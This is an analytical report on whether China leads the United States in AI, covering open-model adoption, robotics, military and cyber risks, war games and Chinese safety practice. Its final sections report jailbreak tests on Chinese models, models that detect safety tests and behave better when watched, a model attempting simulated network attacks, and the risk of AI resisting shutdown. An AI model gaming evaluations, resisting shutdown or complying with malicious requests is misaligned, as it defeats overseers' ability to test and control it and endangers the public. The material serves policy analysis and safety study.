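Most figures on adoption come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers about 1,500 leading open language models, while The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports a Stanford analysis of all downloads from the site. Data on actual use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) analyses these data for investors. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for the models researchers used.

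| Measure | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of leading open models, up to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | Lambert and Brand |
| Share of all Hugging Face downloads, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | The Decoder |
| Share of new adaptations of leading open models, February 2026 | 70% | about 26% | Lambert and Brand |
| Share of use among OpenRouter's top ten open models, January 2026 | 72.7% | at most 27.3% | Lambert and Brand |
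| Share of all OpenRouter use, 2026 | over 50% | under 50% | Asplund |
| Most used family in papers that rely on one model family, first half of 2026 | Qwen, 22% | GPT, 44% | Dunivin |

China leads on all the measures of open models, but the size of its lead depends on what they count. The shares in Stanford's count are much lower than those in Lambert and Brand's, probably because Stanford's includes many kinds of models and small developers that Lambert and Brand's leaves out.

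Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Automated software tests download the same model repeatedly, while a large company may download a model once and run it for millions of customers. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Lambert and Brand also set download targets based on model size. Among large models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, both American, had 17 to 20 times their target. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7, fell well short of theirs.

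OpenRouter's figures measure how much models are used, but they exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenRouter's users can also switch models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most businesses.

Much of the scientific use of Chinese open models is in China. Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of papers with authors at Chinese institutions use one, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Jin and colleagues find that Chinese and American researchers engage with Chinese models at similar rates, but they count references to models, while Dunivin counts only papers that rely on one model family. Researchers everywhere include Qwen in comparisons, but those outside China less often choose it as their main tool.

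Evidence on business use is thinner. Jin and colleagues find that American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. They think companies avoid naming Chinese models for legal and political reasons, so patents understate their use. According to Graylin, a coding model that the American company Cursor presented as its own was an adapted version of Kimi K2.5. Airbnb has said publicly that its customer service system relies heavily on Qwen. But patents also take a long time to appear, and two well-known companies may not be typical of most businesses.

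### Whether popularity creates dependence

Free Chinese models could increase China's influence abroad. A foreign developer who builds a product on one becomes used to its tools. The developer might then rent a Chinese cloud service to run the product, and perhaps later buy Chinese chips. As more developers did the same, Chinese technical practices would become standard, and other countries would be more reluctant to stop using Chinese technology.

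The first step is well under way. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, the Japanese company Rakuten built what was then Japan's largest model on DeepSeek V3, with some government funding. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen. Chan adds that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their cloud services abroad, particularly in emerging markets.

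The later steps are less certain. A developer who has downloaded a model can keep running it even if relations with China break down. In Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, Samm Sacks argues that what matters is who owns and operates the server, not who made the model. Most Chinese models still run on Nvidia chips, so their popularity abroad can increase demand for American hardware.

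Developers have switched models easily in the past, so they could probably leave Qwen too. In January 2024, European models, mostly from the French company Mistral, were the basis for 58% of new adaptations in Lambert and Brand's data. By February 2026, their share was 4%. Meta's Llama reached 44% in August 2024, then fell to 11% as Qwen took over.

A country that needs a new Chinese model every year as the base for its own would be more dependent, and Beijing could pressure it by restricting future releases. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

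China could gain more lasting influence by exporting whole AI systems, including data centres, chips, models and cloud services. Graylin describes this as a long-term plan that depends on better Chinese chips. For now, every chip that Huawei sends abroad is one fewer for Chinese companies, which already have too few. Exporting a model doesn't reduce the supply at home, so China will probably export far more software than hardware while the chip shortage lasts.

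China's influence over standards is also mostly potential. A Chinese standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models, but foreign developers might not follow them.

### Factories, robots and China's diffusion deficit

At home, China's strongest claim to lead in AI use is in manufacturing. Graylin says China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations. The robot maker Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and carmakers such as Xiaomi and NIO are testing humanoids on their assembly lines.

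These uses also fit China's chip supply better than large training runs do. Choyleva argues that vehicles and factory equipment need huge numbers of good-enough chips, not the most advanced ones. A state-backed Chinese company reportedly began producing lithography machines for such chips in July 2026, but the machines still have to prove precise and reliable enough for commercial factories.

However, an industrial robot can repeat a fixed movement without any modern AI, so installations are better evidence of where AI could spread than of where companies already use it. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding lists industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt. He looks at the rate of adoption, while Graylin's figure is a share of the world total. A country with enough factories can install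 most of the world's robots and still use fewer per worker than its rivals.

Ding calls the gap between China's ability to invent and its ability to spread inventions a "diffusion deficit". On an international index of access to and use of digital technology, China ranked 83rd, 67 places behind the United States. Ding also counted the universities that employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, as a measure of how many could train average AI engineers. In 2020 and 2021, China had 29 and the United States had 159. He compares China to the Soviet Union of the 1960s, which had launched the first satellite but was slow to bring new technology into most of its industries.

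The university count is probably out of date, since China now employs more leading AI researchers than the United States. But those researchers could be concentrated in a few universities, and Ding's argument depends on how widely skills have spread. The digital index covers all digital technology, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. Chatbots can spread without new machinery, and ByteDance's Doubao already has more than 100 million daily users.

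Ding and his critics also disagree about whether totals or rates matter more. David Kang, who reviewed Ding's book, argues that China has four times America's population, so it could match America's total output with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that national power depends on efficiency as well as size. By Kang's standard, China could lead in the use of AI even if the average Chinese company used it less than the average American one.

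Qian warns that Americans who fear losing the race often mistake China's ambitions for achievements and assume that individual examples are typical. Beijing's AI Plus targets are ambitions, and the vaccination robot that Choyleva describes on a pig farm in Hebei is one example. The robot had a 93.3% success rate in a research trial, which shows what AI can do on a farm but not how many farms use it.

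### Why wide use earns Chinese labs so little

If Chinese models cost a tenth as much as American ones and processed half the text on a service like OpenRouter, they would account for only about 9% of customer spending. The labs wouldn't get all of that money, because anyone can host an open model and charge for it. According to Asplund, OpenRouter's revenue per unit of text fell by about 60% as Chinese models gained share.

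Chinese business customers are also reluctant to pay for software. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tencent's Yao Shunyu says that many AI products for businesses still come from the United States, largely because customers there are more willing to pay. Many Chinese teams therefore look for customers abroad. According to Lucia's *Better Models Aren't Enough* (2026), competition between Chinese labs is shifting to cost, products and paying users.

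This gives labs a reason to keep their best models closed. Doubao is closed, and Graylin reports that Alibaba is debating whether to favour wide adoption or revenue. But Baidu, whose chief executive had long defended closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025 under pressure from open competitors. If the leading labs closed their best models, China could still lead in open models with its second-best ones, as long as American companies published nothing better.

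The chip shortage also limits Chinese labs' sales. According to Choyleva, demand pushed Moonshot close to the limit of its computing capacity within 48 hours of Kimi K3's launch. The shortage has less effect on how far Chinese models spread, because foreign users who download them supply their own chips. The money from running those models goes to whoever owns the chips, often an American cloud company.

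### Could a lead in use become a lead in models?

Choyleva argues that wide use and progress at the frontier reinforce each other. Use could help a lab build better models by providing revenue or data, but a lab gets less of both when its models have open weights. Graylin notes that Chinese labs can't track in detail how people use downloaded models. The labs learn much more from services they run themselves, such as Doubao.

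Labs can also learn from the improvements that outside developers publish. Jin and colleagues find that the best adapted versions of open models repeatedly match or beat the originals at every size. The gains shrink as models grow, so outside developers help least with frontier models.

Cheap Chinese models could instead narrow the gap by cutting into American labs' earnings. Wu (2026) argues in *Are the US’ AI models better than China’s?* that they are reducing profit margins on premium AI. If prices fell far enough, OpenAI and Anthropic would have less money for compute. That had not happened by early 2026. The two companies' combined annualised revenue was about $44 billion, even though Chinese models had led in open-model downloads for months.

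The link between use and better models is probably strongest in robotics. The internet has plenty of text but few records of how to handle objects, so a country with more robots at work could collect more of the data it needs. Chinese local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data. According to Chan, American companies still lead in self-driving cars and in the models that control robots, but may struggle to match China's scale of production. China could therefore come to lead in robot models while staying behind in language models.

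The value of a lead in use also depends on how fast AI improves. In Ding's historical cases, the gains from wide adoption took decades to appear. If AI-driven acceleration begins by 2028, the country with the best models could get far ahead long before such gains appear. A Chinese lead in use would matter most if AI improves slowly, which would also give China's chipmakers time to catch up.

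## What a Chinese lead would mean for power and security

Other governments would worry about a Chinese lead in AI mainly because of what the Chinese state might do with it. The gravest predictions concern repression, cyber attack and war, and some rest on the assumption that even a short lead could become permanent. Most of this literature describes a race in which the United States leads and China pursues, so its arguments must be adapted somewhat to fit a Chinese lead.

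### The case that it would be grave

Anthropic argues that authoritarian rule has always needed people to watch and punish others, which limits its reach. Police officers cost money, miss things and sometimes refuse orders. If AI systems could read every message and recognise every face, a government could control its population with far fewer people willing to help.

The company also expects a lead to strengthen China's armed forces. It claims a government could deploy a model with a new skill, such as coordinating drones, within weeks. Better models would speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. Its most specific example is Claude Mythos Preview, which can find unknown software flaws and combine them into an attack by itself. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure.

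Two fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, worry more about dependence. In the Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025), they predict that people everywhere will use cheap Chinese AI platforms. Beijing could then influence how social media platforms rank information and how surveillance systems identify risks.

CNAS (2026) studied seven Chinese developers and concluded that their systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. In *When AI runs the operations*, Kraprayoon and Ee cite Anthropic's November 2025 finding about a Chinese state-sponsored group as a sign that China sees the potential of AI agents in cyber operations.

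| Concern | Documented | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Repression in China | AI censorship; facial recognition, biometric data collection and monitoring of communications in Xinjiang | Surveillance and punishment with few human enforcers |
| Surveillance abroad | Chinese exports that help other autocrats stifle dissent | Foreign dependence on systems that Beijing can influence |
| Cyber attack | Chinese models that are useful for offensive operations | First access to a model that finds and combines unknown flaws |
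| Military use | Purchases of DeepSeek models to coordinate uncrewed vehicles and support cyber attacks | New skills in the field within weeks; faster weapons research |

Except for the cyber entry, the "Documented" column relies on a summary by Anthropic, an interested party. But researchers and journalists have also documented the surveillance in Xinjiang at length.

Some of these dangers don't depend on China having the best models. Beijing built its surveillance system in Xinjiang without leading in AI, and a model half a year behind the frontier is good enough to monitor people's messages. But monitoring a whole population takes a lot of compute, so automated repression probably depends more on China's supply of chips than on whether it has the best models. Surveillance exports depend mostly on price and on what foreign governments want.

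Being first matters most in cyberattacks. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected partners so they could repair their software, and Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. A government that had such a model first could exploit the flaws before anyone repaired them.

This kind of head start can be short. Graylin cites benchmarks on which OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos in cyber security. But Chinese labs took longer. Kimi K3 was still far behind the best American models in the British and American tests of July 2026. If China led, American labs might also need months to catch up.

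It is also unclear how much damage better cyber weapons would do. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly been useful tactically and have fallen short of strategic expectations. He gives three reasons and expects AI to change all three, but not equally.

### A war game with an AI attacker

In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a war game about cyber attacks in a crisis over Taiwan. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of two House committees played the American side, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese side. In the scenario, set in summer 2027, a Chinese military exercise effectively quarantines Taiwan, and China wants to delay any American deployment.

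Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways. The other five were newer weak points, such as stolen login details and prompt injection (tricking an AI system into following malicious instructions). A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

The agent first disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport hubs, it attacked the ports again, along with the commercial software and IT services that military contractors rely on. In its last move, it targeted the data that AI systems use to forecast demand and schedule cargo, which would have led American planners to base decisions on false information.

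A few days' delay could matter if Washington was still deciding whether to send forces. But the rules favoured the attacking agent because it could respond to the American defences. If each side had 30 tokens and the Americans put three on each of the ten targets, the agent could win any five by putting six on each.

The game also didn't test a Chinese lead in AI, since neither side had better models than the other. Defense One (2026) reports that the organisers asked journalists to leave before play began, so the public account of the moves comes from CSIS. Before the journalists left, Representative Michael McCaul told participants that cyber would always play a leading part in a war between armed forces.

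### Whether a lead of months could become permanent

Some writers think a short lead could settle the balance of power permanently. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that ability indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who considers it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". If AI improved fast enough, it could go from roughly human to far superhuman ability in those months. Aschenbrenner thinks such an advantage would overcome even nuclear deterrence.

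For China to gain this kind of advantage, AI would have to accelerate its own development enough to maintain or widen China's lead. China would also have to turn its better AI into military or industrial strength before other countries caught up, and its rivals would have to lack an effective nuclear or cyber response.

#### Acceleration

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks (cited in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). If progress were ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

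But China would also have to stay ahead, and most routes to a Chinese lead would leave American labs with more chips, which they could use to catch up. A lead based on China's own chip production would be much easier to keep, but would probably not come before the mid-2030s.

#### Conversion into military strength

Armed forces need time to test a model, connect it to their other systems and train people to use it. Graylin says American certification for national security work can take more than 12 months. He cites reports that the United States planned its recent operations in Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. Chinese agencies face far fewer delays, he says, though he gives no figure for them. The effect of such delays is easy to calculate:

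head start in the field = lead in models + rival's delay − own delay

Suppose China led by six months and deployed new models in its military within one month, while the United States took 12. Chinese forces would then get a model of a given strength 17 months before American forces. If Chinese labs were instead six months behind, with the same deployment delays, Chinese forces would still get it five months earlier. If Anthropic is right that authoritarian governments can adopt models within weeks, faster certification might help the American military more than a slightly larger lead in models.

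New weapons take much longer to build than new software. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine, whose construction formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If China led in AI but needed new weapons, slow production would hold it back, but it would also prevent the United States from quickly fixing any weakness that Chinese AI found in US nuclear forces.

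#### Nuclear and cyber replies

Rendall and colleagues describe two breakthroughs that could defeat a nuclear deterrent. AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that an attacker could destroy them, or it might help build a missile defence that let nothing through. James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that either would work reliably. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that the attacker could not test such a complex operation in real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, random movements and computers with no network connection.

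The attacker would have to succeed against every weapon. Suppose the United States had ten missile submarines at sea and China could destroy each with a probability of 95%. If the outcomes were independent, China would have about a 60% chance of destroying all ten, and a single survivor could destroy many cities. They might not be independent, because one advance in detection could expose the whole fleet. Even then, Chinese leaders would have to risk their country on a method they had never tried in war.

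Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate that AGI might enable a "splendid first cyber strike" that completely prevents the victim from retaliating by cyber means (The Washington Times, 2025). The victim could still launch its nuclear missiles, unless the attack also disabled the systems that command them.

#### The nuclear comparison

The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to both sides. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen argues that it mattered greatly who got the bomb first in the Second World War, because the war would have ended differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it before the United States. He is less sure that coming second, or even fourth, made as much difference in the Cold War.

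The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The United States then built many more weapons to preserve its advantage, but had lost much of it by the early 1960s, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The comparison suggests that a short Chinese lead in AI would be most dangerous during a war, or if Beijing were willing to start one while it was ahead.

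The comparison isn't exact. Unlike an atomic bomb, AI may help to design its successor, which would favour the leader. But as Graylin points out, software and know-how are much harder to secure than large amounts of nuclear material, which helps followers.

A lead of months therefore seems unlikely to give China a lasting advantage, mainly because nuclear retaliation would be so hard to prevent. Anthropic itself says that calling the competition a "race" can give the false impression that there is a finish line. A temporary lead would still be a concern, because Chinese leaders could use it for espionage or coercion even if they later lost it.

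### American misuse, gradual gains and lobbying

Anthropic's argument about human enforcers applies to any government. A president or company that no longer needed the cooperation of soldiers, police officers or employees would be harder to restrain. Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders in general to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. The United States has elections and independent courts, so the risk there is lower than in China, but an American lead would not remove it.

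The United States also plans to use AI against its rivals. Kraprayoon and Ee note that it promised in its March 2026 cyber strategy to adopt AI agents for "network defense and disruption". In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that democracies restrict their rivals' access to chips and build superior, AI-enhanced armed forces. Under his proposal, authoritarian countries could share AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Chinese leaders would probably see this as an attempt to overthrow them, much as American officials fear Chinese domination.

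Other writers expect economic strength to matter more than a sudden breakthrough. The technology writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, accepts that AI is important but doubts that a lead would be decisive, because the other country's labs would follow closely. He wants the United States to generate more power, revive its manufacturing and get workers to use AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) similarly measures success by accumulated gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

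By this measure, China's factories could be a greater advantage than its models, because they could turn moderately good AI into large numbers of drones, ships and robots. If Fearon is right, even overwhelming conventional strength would not let China safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. But Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so an industrial lead could change the military balance there long before it threatened the United States.

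RAND's eight scenarios for a world with AGI include a slower shift of this kind. In "Cold War 2", many organisations develop AGI, which strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and strengthens the United States, while others trail.

Critics also point out that AI companies benefit from fear of a Chinese lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a Californian bill on AI safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". Aschenbrenner started a fund that invests mainly in energy,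 chips and data centres soon after calling for a trillion-dollar building programme to beat China.

Lobbyists can benefit from a claim that is true, so this history is a reason to check the evidence rather than dismiss it. It is more telling that Anthropic and Nvidia use the same threat to justify opposite policies on chip exports. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and once gave OpenAI $30 million. Coefficient Giving has also funded RAND, so critics and supporters of the race story sometimes share a funder.

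### How a trailing United States might respond

Most policy advice assumes that the United States is ahead. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that is one of the closest published tests of a Chinese lead. Participants advised the president through a simulated national security adviser, and RAND ran the scenario six times. In the first part, participants received intelligence reports that Beijing had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claimed to have crossed an AGI threshold and asked for government support.

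Participants often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. They also considered giving American labs access to sensitive or even classified data. Participants who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even at some risk to stability, while those more worried about AI's dangers to humanity were readier to give up some advantage for an agreement with China.

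The exercise suggests how officials might reason, but it doesn't estimate how likely China is to lead. The $200 billion is about twice what Chinese companies spent on AI assets in 2025, and given the current chip shortage, much of it would only push up prices. In the second part, an American company also claims to get there first, so participants never had to respond to a Chinese model that was already ahead.

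#### Tighter controls or a crash programme

The effect of tighter export controls would depend on how China had taken the lead. If it had stolen an American model or overtaken the United States during a slowdown, it would still need foreign chips to stay ahead, and new restrictions could hurt it quickly. They would hurt it much less if China led because it could make enough chips itself. Graylin wants narrower controls but accepts that in a direct conflict some restrictions might give the United States more time.

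A crash programme would also work best if the United States still had more chips. In 2024 the congressional U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. Such a project could concentrate the country's chips on one goal, and a Chinese lead would give it much more political support. It might also lead labs to skip safety work, as Miles Brundage warns in the collection that includes Fearon's paper.

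#### Sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Great powers would threaten to sabotage any AI project that came close to giving a rival dominance. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* explains that the three also want to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading and stop others from reaching superintelligence first.

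If the United States were behind, the threat would work only if American intelligence noticed the decisive project in time, American forces could stop it, and Beijing believed that Washington would accept the risk of retaliation. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyber attacks would be enough. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over what looked like harmless research. They think a government might still take that risk if its rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly, as Washington risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

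Sabotage could also follow from a mistake. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, true or not. Governments can count missiles more easily than they can measure AI. If Washington overestimated a Chinese model, it might attack a project that posed no serious threat. Covert attacks are also hard to trace, so they are harder to deter by threatening retaliation. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* therefore recommends restraint, mutual assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

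#### Negotiation

Whether the United States and China could agree to slow down depends partly on how much each expects to gain by racing. RAND used a game-theory model to weigh the expected benefits of being first against the risks of moving fast. It reports that they could be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Graylin thinks much of the competition is closer to a stag hunt, in which a country that trusts its rival to cooperate does best by cooperating too.

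| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| A country races alone | 5 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| A country holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative values of each outcome for one country. The games differ only in what that country gains by racing alone. If racing alone brings a lasting advantage, worth 5, the country is tempted to race even when its rival holds back. If the advantage is short-lived and worth only 2, it is better for both to hold back, provided that each can trust the other. Exaggerating the value of a short lead could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

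Anthropic thinks talks with China are most promising when the United States is far ahead. By the same logic, the United States would have less influence if it were behind, though it could still offer access to chips as long as China needed them.

#### Riding out a Chinese lead

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This strategy would suit a trailing country because it doesn't depend on regaining the lead.

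Some of the necessary measures are ordinary. After its war game, CSIS recommended stronger login security, backups that attackers can't alter and manual procedures that keep military transport moving when software fails. These measures would also protect American ports and railways from the Chinese hackers who already target them.

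## Whether a leading China would develop AI more or less safely

A leading country could cause a disaster by accident if its labs released a model that helped criminals make weapons, or lost control of an AI system that resisted shutdown. Chinese labs publish little safety testing, and several of their models have been easier to misuse than American ones. There is still a case that China would handle very powerful AI more cautiously, because the Communist Party would not tolerate a technology it couldn't control.

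### The party's interest in control

This case draws on Patel's 2025 podcast interview with Victor Shih, *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. Shih, a specialist in Chinese elite politics at the University of California, San Diego, says the party fears that someone inside or outside its ranks will use AI to take its power. He cites a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, and paraphrases Ding as saying that China can't go all out on AI without knowing where the brakes are. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, describes one of the seven warning at Davos against unrestrained AI competition.

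Shih expects the party to place people who can halt an AI system in government agencies and companies. He is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek can already do this, because every major Chinese internet company has a team with that power. He is inferring this from other companies and has not seen it at DeepSeek.

The full argument that a Chinese lead would be safer has six steps:

1. The party cares more about keeping power than about growth or prestige.
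2. An AI that escaped human control would threaten that power.
3. Officials would notice the danger in time.
4. Their warning would reach someone able to act on it.
5. The leadership would order a stop even with American labs close behind.
6. The order would work.

If steps 3 to 6 each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all four would hold only about 41% of the time. They aren't independent, though, since frightened leaders would make officials search harder. The American government would also have to get through similar steps, with less direct power over its labs.

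Shih gives some support for the first step. He thinks the party will accept slower growth, and even deaths, rather than loosen its control over banks or scientists. The second step is weaker, because the threats he describes are mostly hostile people and forbidden content. His example of a reason to shut down an AI is that it spreads material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than censors can stop it. An obedient AI would strengthen the party, so the wish to keep power could also speed up development as long as leaders believed they were in control.

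#### Noticing the danger

Chinese officials know about loss of control but have not treated it as urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a November 2025 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. CAICT gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority, below data leaks from chatbots, because it thought the harm, though very severe, was unlikely to happen soon. It also noted that Chinese tests mainly check whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks.

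CAICT's benchmark once covered whether models seek power. Its May 2025 update reported only how often models make things up, according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter.

Official attention has grown since then. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and AI-related biological risks. Chinese authorities can also react quickly to a visible danger. When OpenClaw, an AI agent that people install on their own computers, became popular, WeChat users forwarded one warning about it more than 100,000 times. *AI Safety in China #26* adds that the national cybersecurity response team now has separate guidance for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers.

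An AI that was slipping out of control might be much harder to spot, because some models can detect when they are being tested and could behave better then than in real use. The South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional. American evaluators face the same problem, but it is especially a problem for an argument that relies on officials seeing the danger coming.

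#### Passing on bad news

Shih says Chinese leaders often hear from experts, and that the question sessions after Politburo lectures are unscripted. But he says Xi Jinping now makes most decisions in small groups where nobody would dare to contradict him, and that officials who are slow to carry out his wishes risk being purged. An expert could probably explain the danger before Xi had taken a position, but it would be much harder to tell him afterwards that an AI programme he favoured had gone wrong.

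CAICT's tests have found serious problems in Chinese models, but most of the published results are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Officials may know which model did badly, but customers and outside researchers don't, so the developer faces little public pressure to fix it. Companies may take part only because the results are anonymous.

The people with the power to halt AI development would have personal reasons to hesitate. If one of them stopped a prized national company over a false alarm, everyone would know who was responsible, while signs of a real danger might stay ambiguous until late.

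#### Stopping in a race

Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests that it will sometimes accept slower AI progress, though probably to build a chip industry that helps it compete later. Shih thinks that Xi personally wants to win the technology contest with the United States and that the government will help DeepSeek obtain chips.

It isn't clear what legal power Beijing would use to stop a lab. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants a law that would let the State Council suspend the development or use of extremely dangerous AI. Concordia AI reports that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a general AI law yet. The party could probably stop a Chinese company without such a law. Step 6 would be harder if the model's weights were already public, because shutting down the company would not affect anyone else's copy.

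### What Chinese labs publish and how their models behave

The argument that a Chinese lead would be less safe relies on how Chinese labs behave today. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. These counts exclude any tests that labs ran but kept private.

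Chinese companies have also been slow to keep their safety promises. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI developers agreed to publish plans for handling severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had done what they promised, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. DeepSeek did not join the second round of a separate set of Chinese commitments. Unlike most Chinese developers, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has published both a plan for managing frontier risks and its test results.

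Tests of the models themselves give more direct evidence. Several use jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's training to refuse them. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes one such test by Neo Research, the Singapore lab that also studied test awareness.

| Tester and date | Chinese models | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak; American models complied with 8% | Anthropic |
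| CAICT, July 2025 | 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai | Two high risk, nine medium, three low, one "controllable" | Concordia AI |
| Independent assessment, April 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Failed to refuse requests about weapons of mass destruction far more often than American frontier models | Anthropic |
| Neo Research, June 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Max, Kimi K2.6 | A three-year-old jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's model but not on the other two | The Next Web |
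| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks | UK AISI and CAISI |

The 94% figure is the most striking, but it comes from one jailbreak and a 2025 model. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek and Moonshot. The newer results suggest that Chinese labs now differ considerably from each other, with DeepSeek's models among the easier to misuse.

CAICT is a Chinese state think tank with no obvious reason to make Chinese models look bad, which makes its findings useful. In its tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. CAICT tested only Chinese models, so its results don't show whether American ones would have done better.

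The assessment of Kimi K3 can't settle that comparison either, because UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. In one test, each model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so real companies would be harder to attack. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven. Without safeguards, the strongest American models are therefore more dangerous than K3, and the public's safety depends on their owners keeping the safeguards on and the weights secret.

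### Weights that nobody can recall

Moonshot published K3's weights under a custom licence soon after the assessment, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A licence can deter legitimate businesses but not criminals. UK AISI explains that a developer can watch for misuse, filter requests and ban users only while it controls access to the model. Users who have the weights can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The institute found that safeguards on recent open-weight models did little to hinder its tests.

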